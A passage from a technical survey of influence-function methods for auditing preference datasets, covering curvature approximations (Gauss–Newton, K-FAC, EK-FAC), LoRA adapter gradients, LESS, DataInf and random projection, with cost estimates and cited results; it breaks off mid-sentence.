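Suppose a thousand mislabelled pairs, all with a margin of −2, share one direction in parameter space, and a thousand correctly labelled pairs, all with a margin of 2, share another. The query gradient is equally strong along both, and damping is negligible. A pair's influence score is then proportional to its weight σ(−m) divided by the curvature along its direction. With Gauss–Newton curvature, this ratio is 0.88/0.105, or 8.4, for each mislabelled pair and 0.12/0.105, or 1.1, for each correctly labelled pair. The empirical Fisher reverses the ranking, giving 0.88/0.776, or 1.1, for each mislabelled pair and 0.12/0.014, or 8.4, for each correctly labelled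 pair. The mislabelled pairs' large gradients inflate the curvature along their shared direction, and dividing by that curvature lowers the score of every pair along it, including the mislabelled pairs that the auditor is looking for.

The reversal occurs only if few other pairs share the mislabelled pairs' direction. If correctly labelled pairs about flattery have gradients pointing the opposite way along the same line, both groups share one curvature and keep their order. The two matrices also agree on average when the model's confidence is well calibrated. If the model gives one response a probability of 88% and labellers disagree with it 12% of the time, the average empirical Fisher weight is 0.88 × 0.014 + 0.12 × 0.776, or 0.105 again. The matrices differ in directions where labels are wrong much more often than the model's confidence implies, as happens with a systematic labelling error.

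This form of curvature is common in large-scale tools. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues stack the training gradients into a matrix G and use GᵀG plus damping. They call this the Gauss–Newton matrix, but if the rows were per-pair gradients from a preference loss, it would have the empirical Fisher weights. Multiplying each stored gradient by e^(m/2) before forming GᵀG would give the Gauss–Newton weights, because σ(m)/σ(−m) equals eᵐ. This correction takes almost no computation and requires storing only the margin m in addition to the gradients.

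In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the training gradient but not the curvature estimate. They were tracing facts to the documents a model learned them from. The gradient for a token predicted with probability p contains a factor 1 − p, so a confidently predicted token contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact in question. Dropping this factor improved retraining results for EK-FAC and two other methods on an outside benchmark, by up to 4.9 times. For a preference pair, p is σ(m) and the factor is σ(−m), so the equivalent change is to replace σ(−m)∇m with ∇m. That would restore memorised pairs to the ranking, but the scores would no longer estimate the effect of changing a pair's weight at the current checkpoint. Yu and colleagues tested facts, so whether the change helps with preferences is an open question.

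### One block per layer, two factors per block

Even the Gauss–Newton matrix has one row and one column for every parameter. K-FAC first cuts it into blocks by zeroing every entry that links two different layers. This assumes that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated, so that a change in one layer doesn't alter the best change in another. A program can then invert each layer's block separately, and every influence score becomes a sum over layers.

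A single block is still far too big to store. The feed-forward layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B contain 4,096 × 14,336 weight matrices, each with 58.7 million parameters. The block for one such matrix has 58.7 million rows and columns and about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries, which would take up 14 petabytes at 32 bits each.

K-FAC shrinks the block by using the outer-product structure of the gradient. At one token, the gradient of the weight matrix is gaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient with respect to its output. (For the curvature of a pair, g comes from the margin, scaled by the square root of σ(m)σ(−m).) Written as one long vector, gaᵀ is the Kronecker product a ⊗ g, which lists every product of an entry of a with an entry of g. The outer product of this vector with itself is (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), and the block is its average. K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product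 of the averages:

average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ggᵀ

One of these covariance matrices is 4,096 × 4,096 and the other is 14,336 × 14,336. Together they have 222 million entries, 15 million times fewer than the full block. The inverse is also simple, since (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To apply it to a query gradient, we arrange the gradient as a matrix V and compute S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

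K-FAC's approximation is exact if a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients, which they generally aren't. Suppose an input a is 1 on the 1% of tokens that contain praise and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient g of some output follows the same pattern. The true curvature for the weight connecting them is the average of a²g², which is 0.01. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of g², each 0.01, and gets 0.0001. It therefore underestimates the curvature by a factor of 100 and, before damping, overstates influence along that direction by the same factor.

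K-FAC also needs an assumption about how tokens are correlated, because a sequence's gradient is a sum of outer products over all its tokens. Fitting A and S token by token treats these terms as independent in every direction. Summing 500 tokens multiplies the curvature by 500 if the terms are independent with mean zero, but by 500², or 250,000, if they are identical. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* suggests that directions related to grammar may be close to the independent case, while directions related to a text's overall topic show long-range correlations. Flattery is probably more like a topic, because it can affect a whole response.

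### Correcting the eigenvalues and applying the inverse

EK-FAC corrects part of this error. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each. The two factors can be written as A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ, where the columns of Q are eigenvectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and K-FAC's eigenvalue for it is the product of their eigenvalues.

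EK-FAC keeps the combined eigenvectors and measures the curvature along each one directly. It takes the complete gradient of each training example, summed over tokens, and averages its squared component along the eigenvector. This gives the correct 0.01 in the example of the tokens with praise, and it also accounts for correlations between tokens. EK-FAC can't correct the eigenvectors themselves. If the true directions of high curvature aren't combinations of one input pattern with one output pattern, the matrix omits the remaining correlations between the chosen directions.

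The calculation for a query then runs layer by layer:

1. Arrange the query gradient as a matrix V and rotate it into the eigenvector coordinates: V′ = Q_SᵀVQ_A.
2. Divide each entry of V′ by its corrected eigenvalue plus the damping λ.
3. Rotate the result back by multiplying by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

Taking the inner product of this result with a per-pair gradient and summing over the layers gives the influence score, up to sign. The rotations take 4.3 × 10¹² operations for one 4,096 × 14,336 matrix. Mistral-7B has 96 such matrices, so a GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about one second per query to process them all.

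*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* set λ in each layer to 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue. The inverse therefore multiplies the gradient by at most 10 divided by that mean, even in flat directions. Tying λ to the mean is particularly useful for preference pairs, whose curvature falls sharply as training proceeds. A pair's Gauss–Newton weight drops by a factor of 38 when its margin grows from 0 to 5. A fixed λ that suited the start of training could be much larger than the eigenvalues by the end, making the scores little more than plain gradient inner products.

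### Keeping the two responses together

Software written for single sequences will happily process the chosen and rejected responses as two unrelated examples. Let u be the gradient of the chosen response's score and v that of the rejected response's, so that ∇m = u − v. Then

∇m∇mᵀ = uuᵀ + vvᵀ − uvᵀ − vuᵀ

and treating the responses as independent drops the last two terms. Suppose u and v both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, as they might for two versions of the same answer. The part they share cancels in u − v, so the true curvature along the shared direction is zero (leaving out the factor σ(m)σ(−m)). The independent version gives it 1.9. Along the direction of their difference, the true curvature is 0.2 and the independent version gives 0.1. An audit would then understate influence along whatever the two responses have in common, such as their subject matter, and overstate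 it along what distinguishes them, with errors that vary from pair to pair according to how similar the responses are.

K-FAC's factors lose these cross terms even if the software runs both responses through the pairwise loss together. The two responses have opposite signs in g, but the signs cancel in ggᵀ, so S doesn't distinguish which response a token came from. EK-FAC can recover much of what K-FAC loses, provided the eigenvalue step uses the gradient of the whole pair, summed over both sequences with their signs kept. The correction therefore probably matters more for preference pairs than for ordinary text.

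The shared prompt allows a further improvement. A left-to-right language model gives each prompt token the same input vector a whichever response follows, so the token's two contributions combine exactly into (g⁺ − g⁻)aᵀ, where g⁺ and g⁻ are its output gradients from the chosen and rejected scores. Subtracting g⁻ from g⁺ before computing S preserves the cancellation on the prompt, which may be most of the text in a long conversation.

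### Time and memory

Fitting EK-FAC takes one pass over the data for A and S, an eigendecomposition of each, and a second pass for the corrected eigenvalues. For a million pairs of 1,000 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model, a plain forward and backward pass takes about 29 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. Updating the factors roughly doubles that. In the 4,096 × 14,336 layer, adding one token's aaᵀ and ggᵀ takes 444 million operations, while the forward and backward passes take 352 million. The first data pass takes a little over 60 GPU-hours, and the second, which must rotate every gradient, takes about 70. The eigendecompositions add little. Fitting on all the data would take roughly 135 GPU-hours, several times as long as the 29-hour pass that scores the pairs afterwards.

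Fitting on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs would take about 80 minutes. If the gradient components are normally distributed, each corrected eigenvalue would have a sampling error of 1.4%. The error is much larger for rare behaviours. If only one pair in a thousand has any gradient along some direction, the sample contains about ten such pairs, and the error in that direction's eigenvalue is about 55%. Using the full million pairs reduces it to about 5%. An auditor who suspects a particular rare problem could oversample pairs that seem related to it and reduce their weights in the averages to compensate.

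Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, subsampled in this way on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They used the same sample of five million sentences to fit the curvature and to search for influential examples. They also left out the eigenvalue correction, and the second pass it requires, because in their experience it didn't clearly improve attribution. But they fitted K-FAC to compressed gradients, in which a random projection has already mixed the original directions, so their experience is weak evidence against the correction for full gradients.

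Memory is the tighter limit. A layer with M inputs and P outputs needs M² + P² numbers for the eigenvectors and MP for the eigenvalues. That is M/P + P/M + 1 times the layer's own MP parameters, or 3 times for a square matrix and 4.8 times for a 4,096 × 14,336 one. The feed-forward layers of Mistral-7B need 27 billion numbers, or 108 GB at 32 bits, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. *Usable XAI* (2024), among other works, still applied EK-FAC to Mistral-7B and to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Because the blocks are independent, a program can load one layer at a time when it processes a query, which takes about 1.1 GB. Fitting is harder because every layer's statistics accumulate during the same pass, so the program must spread them over several GPUs or go through the data repeatedly with a few layers at a time.

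A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has layers of the same proportions, and its feed-forward layers alone would need about 1.1 terabytes. For its largest models, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* divided each layer into smaller blocks, which saves memory by discarding correlations within the layer, and left out the attention parameters. Liu and colleagues benchmarked K-FAC and EK-FAC on Qwen models of up to 110 billion parameters using four 141 GB GPUs, but they projected inputs and output gradients down to 64 numbers each. This cuts the storage for a layer from 281 million numbers to about 12,000, but it also reduces accuracy, which is covered in the discussion of random projection.

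### How much accuracy each step gives up

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* tested whether EK-FAC accurately predicts the response that influence functions actually approximate. It measured this response by directly optimising models with extra weight on one example while keeping them close to their current parameters and outputs, and compared the results with the predicted influences of 500 random training examples. On small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC's predictions correlated with the measured response about as well as those of LiSSA, the standard iterative solver. Both methods did better than plain gradient inner products, although these can sometimes be better at finding helpful pairs in preference data.

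Matching LiSSA would be strong evidence of accuracy if LiSSA were close to exact. Wang and colleagues show that stopping such a solver early has the same effect as adding damping, which mostly distorts the solution in directions of low curvature. The two methods might therefore have similar correlations but make different errors. The test also doesn't include retraining.

Hong and colleagues measured the steps separately, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained eight-layer networks, 16 units wide, on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, 8 × 8 pixels each. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds each, 5,000 runs per setting. They also measured matrix error by multiplying a vector by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, which should return the original vector. The table divides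 the total deterioration between the exact Hessian and K-FAC among the four steps:

| Step | Matrix error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Removing links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Exact blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

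More accurate matrices gave better scores overall, but the size of a matrix error poorly predicted how much it lowered the score. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the links between layers accounted for 8% of the matrix error but nearly half of the lost LDS. The eigenvalue correction was clearly worthwhile at every stage. It requires one more pass over the data and recovers all of the loss in the table's last row.

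It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Ten epochs on a small network trained from scratch may have little in common with one or two epochs of DPO on a pretrained model, so the 72% is not a reliable forecast. Hong and colleagues used no transformers, and they discarded very small eigenvalues, whereas an audit would use damping. The share of matrix error from ignoring links between layers also rose from 7% with one hidden layer to 13% with eight, which is discouraging for large models because a 7-billion-parameter transformer typically has 32 blocks of several layers each.

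Wang and colleagues' algorithm, ASTRA, removes the last three approximations in the table but needs much more computation for each query. It starts from EK-FAC's answer, multiplies it by the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, estimated from a small batch of training data, and compares the product with the query gradient. If the answer were exact, the two would match on average. ASTRA applies EK-FAC's inverse to the difference, adds a fraction of the result to the answer, and repeats. Errors in EK-FAC slow the process but don't bias the final result. ASTRA needed 200 to 300 iterations in their experiments, while the same solver without EK-FAC can need thousands.

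The LDS improved in almost every setting, to around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging over separately trained models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on an image classifier, where the averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. Part of that gain comes from averaging, and EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which a transformer doesn't have. The experiments also included GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences of Wikipedia text, checked against 1,000 retrained models. Some of EK-FAC's low LDS in Quirke and colleagues' comparison is therefore probably due to its approximate curvature rather than its use of a single checkpoint. The two studies define the LDS target differently, so comparing their figures wouldn't show how much.

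Wang and colleagues also found that low-curvature directions contribute a great deal to accuracy. The LDS dropped substantially when they restricted the influence calculation to high-curvature directions. K-FAC's errors and the choice of damping matter most in low-curvature directions, and a preference dataset leaves a model with many of these because each pair supplies one direction.

ASTRA is easy to adapt to preference pairs. The product of one pair's Gauss–Newton term and a vector v is ∇m scaled by the number σ(m)σ(−m)(∇m·v), which keeps all the cross terms between the two responses. With Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 settings, 300 iterations on batches of 16, a query on the 7-billion-parameter model would take 10 to 15 GPU-minutes. But batches of 16 pairs may be too noisy, since each pair supplies only one direction of curvature. With batches of 256, which Wang and colleagues used for most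 of their small networks, 200 iterations would take about two GPU-hours per query. Twenty queries would then take around 40 GPU-hours, somewhat more than the single pass that scores all million pairs against them.

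## Gradients restricted to LoRA adapters

The compute and storage requirements described so far all grow with the number of parameters in a gradient. Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, in 2021 as a way to fine-tune with fewer resources. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Developers use it mainly to save memory during training, but it also shortens the gradient of each preference pair by a factor of about 200.

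### From 8 billion entries to 42 million

A LoRA adapter changes a layer's frozen weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + γUD

where D is a small matrix that reduces the layer's input to r numbers, U is another that expands those r numbers to the size of the output, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. (Most software calls D and U lora_A and lora_B.) The number r is the adapter's rank. A layer with Nᵢ inputs and Nₒ outputs has NᵢNₒ weights, but its adapter has only r(Nᵢ + Nₒ). For a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix, that is 58.7 million weights against 295,000 at rank 16.

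Min and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B using rank-16 adapters and report gradients with 42 million entries. That count is consistent with adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of the model's 32 blocks. At 32 bits per entry, one gradient takes about 160 MB, compared with 32 GB for all 8 billion weights. Gradients for a million pairs would still take 160 TB, so fitting them on an 8 TB drive requires shortening each one by another factor of 20, usually by random projection.

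Computing time falls much less, because backpropagation must still pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in the early blocks. It skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which saves about a third of the arithmetic. Processing a million pairs of 1,000 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 19 GPU-hours instead of 29.

Even with LoRA adapters, the curvature matrix is too large to invert directly. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a reward model with only 1 billion parameters, using rank-8 adapters on its attention matrices. That left about 1.2 million trainable parameters, but the Hessian for those parameters would fill nearly 6 terabytes. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias instead ran an iterative solver once for each of 100 validation pairs.

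### Trained adapters and proxy adapters

What the shorter gradient leaves out depends on how the developer trained the model. If the developer trained it through the adapter, the frozen weights stayed fixed, so the adapter's gradient covers every weight that changed, except those in a reward model's newly trained output layer, which has only a few thousand weights and is easy to include. The influence formula is then the same, with the adapter's parameters as θ, and restricting the gradient adds no error.

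The other errors remain when gradients are restricted to adapters. Gemma-2B, the model on which EK-FAC did no better than guessing, was trained through adapters. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B through adapters on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. In one of their two tasks, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when each fact had one document, and 45% when each had 50.

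Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using rank-32 adapters on every linear layer. After training, about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were harmful. Removing a random 20% of the examples and retraining barely changed that figure. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each result averages 12 retrained models. They used supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs, and also compressed the adapter gradients.

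The situation is different if the developer fine-tuned all the weights. An auditor can train an adapter afterwards on the same data, but that produces a second model, a proxy, and the influence scores describe the proxy. Let G be the loss gradient with respect to a layer's full weight matrix. By the chain rule, the two adapter matrices have gradients

∇U = γGDᵀ and ∇D = γUᵀG

LoRA gradients contain only the parts of G whose input pattern lies along one of D's r directions or whose output pattern lies along one of U's. For the 4,096 × 14,336 matrix at rank 16, they cover 0.5% of the dimensions. A preference pair that moved the fully fine-tuned model along the other 99.5% can score close to zero, even if its effect was large. Whether this matters in practice depends on how well the adapter's directions match those that full fine-tuning used.

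The proxy also has its own margins. A pair that the deployed model has memorised may be new to a proxy trained on a small sample, in which case the pair's weight σ(−m) is much larger under the proxy.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues obtained adapters for fully fine-tuned models without further training. They subtracted the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and used a singular value decomposition to approximate each difference with a rank-4 product UD. Adding this product to the pretrained weights loses any part of the difference that a rank-4 matrix can't represent. An auditor could avoid this by keeping that part in the frozen weights. The model's outputs would then not change, and the gradients would be those of the deployed model, although they would still cover only a few directions.

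### Why a new adapter needs a warm-up run

A newly created adapter must not change the model, so the standard initialisation sets U to zero and fills D with random numbers. The gradient ∇D = γUᵀG is then zero for every pair. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) describes how this can spoil a comparison between gradient-based and random selection of parameters. Importance scores computed from gradients at initialisation are zero for every parameter in D, so the two methods select from different pools of parameters.

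The other half of the gradient, γGDᵀ, is nonzero, but D is random, so this half captures each layer's inputs only along 16 arbitrary directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. These directions have no connection with flattery or anything else in the training data. After a few updates, U is no longer zero and D begins to adapt to the data.

DPO gives another reason to train the adapter before computing gradients. If the adapter starts from the reference model, the two models are identical and every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, so the gradients don't yet reflect which pairs are easy or hard for the model.

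### How LESS scores training examples

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, developed the best-known method of this kind. Its purpose is to choose instruction data that will teach a model a particular skill, given a handful of examples of the skill. The steps are:

1. Train an adapter on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each. For Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues used rank 128 on all the attention matrices, giving 135 million parameters.
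2. At each checkpoint, compute the adapter gradient g of every training example and convert it into the update that the Adam optimizer would make.
3. Average the ordinary gradients of the examples that show the skill. This is the query gradient.
4. Shorten both vectors by random projection.
5. Take the cosine similarity between the update and the query gradient at each checkpoint, multiply it by the average learning rate in that epoch, and add up the four results.

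Step 2 uses the running averages that Adam kept during the warm-up, μ for the gradient and ν for its square. With Adam's usual settings, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update for each parameter is

(0.9μ + 0.1g) / √(0.999ν + 0.001g²)

Dividing by the gradient's typical size means that the same g moves a parameter whose gradients are usually around 0.01 about 100 times further than one whose gradients are usually around 1. LESS accounts for this but doesn't use a Hessian, so its score predicts how much one training step on an example would lower the query loss. Xia and colleagues point out that, unlike an influence function, their score doesn't support claims about what would have happened had the model trained without the example.

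The cosine in step 5 corrects a bias towards short examples. Instruction tuning averages the loss over the tokens in a response, so long responses have smaller gradients and lower inner products. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, which probably creates a bias towards long examples, and the cosine removes that too.

For preference pairs, the formula in step 2 can give all well-fitted pairs nearly identical scores. A pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of only 0.007, so its g may be negligible next to 0.9μ. Its update is then almost entirely the running average, which is the same for every pair. Removing μ from the formula would fix this problem. The cosine would then cancel the weight σ(−m) almost completely, and pairs would be ranked by the direction of their gradients alone.

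Xia and colleagues measured how much the warm-up helps by selecting 5% of 270,000 examples, training Llama-2-7B on them and averaging its accuracy over three benchmarks:

| How the 5% was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0% |
| Gradients without any warm-up | 46.2% |
| Warm-up on 5% of the data, one checkpoint | 47.8% |
| Warm-up on 5%, four checkpoints | 49.3% |
| Warm-up on 25%, four checkpoints | 49.9% |
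| Warm-up on all the data, four checkpoints | 50.5% |

Without a warm-up, the gradients were hardly better than chance. That row had to use plain gradients because Adam's running averages didn't exist yet, but this explains little of the gap, since plain gradients still reached 49.7% after a warm-up on all the data. Most of the benefit comes from the first 5% of the data, which is reassuring for audits of large datasets. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) still uses *LESS*'s rank of 128 and 5% warm-up sample.

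Four checkpoints require four passes over the data. The gradient computation took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and at the same speed per token, a million pairs of 1,000 tokens would take over 500 hours.

The proxy can sometimes be a different model from the one of interest. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients worked about as well for Mistral-7B as data chosen with Mistral's own. But when Xia and colleagues used the smaller Pythia models to choose data for Llama-2-7B, the results on one benchmark ranged from 48.7% to 53.0%, against 52.7% for random data. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that influence scores carry over between model families but work best on the model that produced them. An adapter on the same base model should be a closer proxy than a different model, though neither experiment tested this. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* adapts LESS to DPO pairs for OLMo 2 7B,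 and its results are covered later with other work on real preference data.

### Deriving DataInf

EK-FAC can add curvature to an adapter by treating D and U as two separate linear layers. But this saves almost none of the memory for the covariance matrices. D still receives 4,096 inputs and U still produces 14,336 outputs, so the two large covariance matrices are the same size as for the full layer. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that needs no matrices.

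DataInf works on one layer at a time. Let gᵢ be pair i's gradient in a layer with d trainable parameters, and q the query's gradient in the same layer. The curvature matrix is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, which is the empirical Fisher, plus damping λ. DataInf swaps the average and the inverse:

[average of (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)]⁻¹ ≈ average of [(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹]

The two sides generally differ. For the numbers 1 and 3, the inverse of the average is 0.5, while the average of the inverses is 0.67. The advantage of the right-hand side is that each matrix in it is simple. It multiplies a vector along gᵢ by λ + ‖gᵢ‖² and any perpendicular vector by λ, so the inverse only has to undo these two multiplications. The Sherman–Morrison formula does this:

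(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

For a perpendicular vector, the second term vanishes and leaves 1/λ. Along gᵢ, the bracket equals λ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²), which leaves 1/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²). Averaging over the pairs and applying the result to the query gives

h = (1/λ) [q − average of (q·gᵢ) gᵢ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

The influence of pair k is −h·gₖ, summed over the layers. One pass over the gradients computes h and a second pass computes the scores, using only vectors of length d. In Kwon and colleagues' test with 4,500 training examples, DataInf took 13 seconds and the exact inverse took more than three hours. Min and colleagues apply the same formula to preference pairs.

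DataInf largely avoids the distortion that the empirical Fisher causes when labels are wrong. With the recommended damping, a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue, the average ‖gᵢ‖² is 10d times λ. Dividing by λ + ‖gᵢ‖² therefore almost cancels the size of each pair's gradient, so a mislabelled pair counts no more in the curvature estimate than a correctly labelled one. In the earlier example with a thousand pairs of each kind, the mislabelled pairs would score about seven times as high as the others, the same ratio as with Gauss–Newton curvature.

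### The error bound and the size of a layer

DataInf swaps the order of averaging and inversion. Kwon and colleagues bound the resulting error by a constant times d², where d is the number of gradient entries, provided that the entries are bounded and the damping λ doesn't approach zero. Their proof expands the inverse around the average matrix, so the error depends on the squared distance between each pair's matrix and the average. That distance is at most proportional to the sum of the d squared gradient entries, so its square grows at most as d². The constant contains 1/λ³, so weak damping makes the bound much looser. Replacing 58.7 million weights with 295,000 adapter parameters lowers the bound by a factor of about 40,000, and Kwon and colleagues argue that this is why DataInf suits adapters.

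The bound is a weak argument on its own because, for large d, it allows errors larger than 1/λ. Both versions of the inverse have eigenvalues between 0 and 1/λ, so they can't differ by more than 1/λ in any direction, whatever the size of the layer.

The formula gives a better reason to expect trouble in large layers. DataInf's inverse has the form (1/λ)(I − M), where M averages the terms gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²). The eigenvalues of each term add up to less than 1, so those of M do too. Multiplying a gradient by I − M can therefore remove almost all of its component along one direction, or about 1% of its component along each of a hundred directions. The exact inverse can remove nearly all of the component along all hundred.

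If a layer has 1,000 parameters, with a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and 0 in the rest, the recommended damping is 0.01. Under the exact inverse, an equal push then moves the parameters 101 times as far along a flat direction as along a curved one. Under DataInf, that ratio is 1.01 if all the pairs have gradients of the same length, so its scores are almost the same as plain gradient inner products. Larger layers can have more curved directions, so DataInf tends to lose more of the curvature there.

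Kwon and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, with adapters on its value matrices and compared several methods with the exact inverse. On one dataset at rank 1, DataInf's scores correlated at 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for plain inner products and 0.45 for ten iterations of LiSSA. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4. The largest of these adapters had about 8,000 parameters per matrix. A rank-16 adapter on one of Llama-3-8B's feed-forward matrices has 36 times as many.

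DataInf did far better than plain inner products in another test, which trained Llama-2-13B on ten types of arithmetic word problem and used each method to find the training problems of the same type as a test problem. The probability of ranking a matching problem above a non-matching one was 0.77 with inner products and 1.00 with DataInf. With only ten templates, the gradients probably lie mostly along a few directions, and DataInf works best in that case. A preference dataset covering thousands of topics is likely to be harder.

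### One adapter, many factorisations

Adapters also introduce an ambiguity of scale that full weights don't have. Multiplying U by 10 and dividing D by 10 leaves the product UD, and so the model, unchanged, but it makes ∇U = γGDᵀ ten times smaller and ∇D = γUᵀG ten times larger. In a plain inner product between two pairs' gradients, U's contribution shrinks by a factor of 100 and D's grows by a factor of 100, which can change how pairs rank by influence. The exact inverse Hessian would compensate for the rescaling, but damping interferes with this. Setting λ separately for U and D, in proportion to their mean squared gradients, removes the effect of this kind of overall rescaling.

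*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) rewrote six trained adapters without changing what they compute. Of the 12 rank components with the largest gradients, typically only 33% to 42% remained in the top 12 afterwards. Converting both versions to a standard form restored complete agreement. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that weight decay brings an adapter's two matrices into balance (UᵀU = DDᵀ) once training reaches a stationary point. One or two epochs of preference training may stop well before that. An auditor who compares adapter gradients without curvature should therefore balance the two matrices first. Balanced matrices can still differ by a rotation of the r components, but a rotation doesn't change the inner product of two complete gradients.

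### Comparisons with full gradients, ranks and layers

Few studies directly compare adapter and full-parameter gradients, and the closest comparisons come from other tasks. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) uses gradients to detect whether a text was in a language model's pretraining data. On two small datasets, training only adapters gave slightly better detection than training all the weights. Restricting gradients to adapters therefore doesn't always lose useful information, although detecting pretraining text is a different problem from predicting the effect of removing it.

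The same experiments varied the rank and placement of the adapters on LLaMA-7B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts, the method detected 77% of seen texts with rank 4, 82% with rank 8 and 84% with rank 16. It detected 79% with adapters on the attention layers alone and 72% with adapters on the feed-forward layers alone. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses the losses of briefly trained adapters to select training data, and reducing the rank from 4 to 2 lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Low ranks seem to be enough for these coarse decisions, but neither work measured how rank affects the LDS.

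The choice of layers may matter more. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divided the adapter parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, into 128 groups and computed an LDS from each group alone. Some groups scored highly, while others, particularly in shallower blocks, contributed very little. For language models, *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that the middle attention layers gave better influence estimates than the embedding layers at the start, contradicting earlier advice. Li and colleagues left out the first half of the layers in two models with about 7 billion parameters, and their scores hardly changed.

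Omitting those layers would halve the storage and let backpropagation stop halfway through the model. The 19 GPU-hours for a million pairs would fall to about 15. But Li and colleagues showed only that two sets of estimates agree, since they didn't check either set by retraining.

None of these comparisons used a preference loss. There is no published measurement of how much less accurate a proxy adapter is than full gradients on preference pairs, or of how that gap varies with rank. Results from ordinary text may not carry over, because a pair's gradient depends on the difference between the gradients of two similar responses. That difference might lie in a few directions that a small adapter captures well, or in directions that it misses. Measuring the gap would require fully fine-tuning a small model on preference pairs, scoring the pairs with both kinds of gradient, and testing both sets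 of scores against the same retrained models.

Quirke and colleagues advise developers who control training to train an adapter from the start and choose its rank to fit the attribution budget. This avoids the proxy problem, but their accuracy tests don't show how much a lower rank reduces accuracy.

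## Random projection of gradients

With rank-16 adapters, the gradients of a million preference pairs still fill 160 terabytes. Random projection shortens each gradient further, from d entries to k, by multiplying it by a k × d matrix of random numbers. The matrix requires no training and doesn't depend on the data, and the method works on full gradients too. The usual justification is a 1984 proof by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss that a projection to k dimensions can preserve the distances among n points to within a fraction ε if k is at least a constant times log(n)/ε². This condition doesn't depend on d, so by this standard a gradient with 7 billion entries needs no more numbers after projection than one with 42 million.

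### The size of the error

Influence scores are computed from inner products. For example, the inner product of u = (2, 1, 0, 1) and v = (1, 0, 2, 1) is 3. To estimate it, we can give each position a random sign, say +, −, +, +, and add up the signed entries of each vector. The sums are 2 for u and 4 for v, and their product, 8, is an estimate of the inner product.

The estimate is poor but unbiased. Flipping all four signs leaves the product unchanged, so there are only eight sign patterns to consider. The eight products are 16, 8, 4, −4 and four zeros, and their average is exactly 3. Terms such as u₁v₁ keep their sign in every pattern, while cross terms such as u₁v₃ cancel because they are positive in half of the patterns and negative in the other half.

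The standard deviation of a single product is 5.9. A projection to k numbers averages over k sign patterns, which reduces the standard deviation to 5.9/√k, or 0.19 for a k of 1,000. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity ρ, and with entries spread over many positions, the general formula is

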